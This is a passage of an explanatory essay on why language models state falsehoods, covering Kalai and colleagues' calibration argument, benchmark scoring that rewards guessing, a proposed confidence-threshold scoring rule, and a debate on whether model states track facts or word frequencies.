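The last term, δ, measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match how often things occur. It takes the statements that the model ranks above the threshold and compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in real text. If the two totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would lower the loss. Training on the usual objective should therefore make δ small, and a small δ implies the errors.

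Suppose, for example, 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. A statistical rule due to Alan Turing then implies that about 20% of new birthday statements from the same sources would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A calibrated base model states dates about as often as its sources do, and it can only guess these people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the training text was true.

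The proof applies to any system that fits the distribution of language in this way, whether or not it predicts one token at a time, so it does not support the idea that autocomplete in particular causes falsehoods. It also does not imply that falsehoods are inevitable. A program could avoid them by answering from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it would not be a calibrated model of ordinary text.

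Other errors have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 often miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contained all the information it needed. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly, so Kalai and colleagues mainly attribute the mistake to a poor model for the task. A base model may also repeat errors from its training text, but the proof excludes these by assuming that the text has none. In an earlier version of the framework, according to *Innovation* (2026), a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. Under that definition, a model that repeated a popular falsehood would make no error, so the definition differs greatly from what users mean by a hallucination.

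Post-training reduces some falsehoods and could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even that guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

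They propose stating a confidence threshold t in a test's instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would score 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer would lose 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average.

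The part of the explanation about pre-training is a theorem with stated assumptions, and it fits the finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. The part about scoring is a plausible argument about incentives, especially since reinforcement learning on checked answers often uses the same scores of 1 and 0, but the paper includes no experiment showing that changing the tests makes models more honest. If the argument is right, assistants give false birthdays partly because of what developers chose to reward, which developers could change.

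### Word statistics and wider functions

A model can be sensitive to word statistics and still have functions that depend on the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system's accuracy does not determine which functions it has. By the same reasoning, McCoy and colleagues' finding that word frequency influences a model's answers does not settle whether something in the model also tracks the facts. When GPT-4 answered 30 for a list of 29 letters, it may have had an accurate internal count that the greater frequency of "30" outweighed. The counting component would then have performed its function, and the error would have arisen later.

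This reply is worth little unless some evidence could count against it. Questions whose most common answer is false could provide such evidence. Suppose a model's judges had rewarded accuracy, and researchers found an internal state in the model that supposedly tracks capital cities. If the state followed whichever city people mention most, and the model gave correct answers only to questions that closely resembled those the judges had scored, it would be hard to maintain that the state's function is to track capitals.

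A more direct test would be to tune two copies of the same base model, one with judges who prefer the true answer and the other with judges who prefer the answer that people give most often. If the same state became equally influential in both copies and guided their answers in the same way, its link to the truth could not explain why tuning had kept it. If it became influential only in the first copy, Coelho Mollo and Millière would have much better evidence than accuracy scores. An open model such as Olmo 3 would be a practical place to start because its training data and intermediate versions are available.
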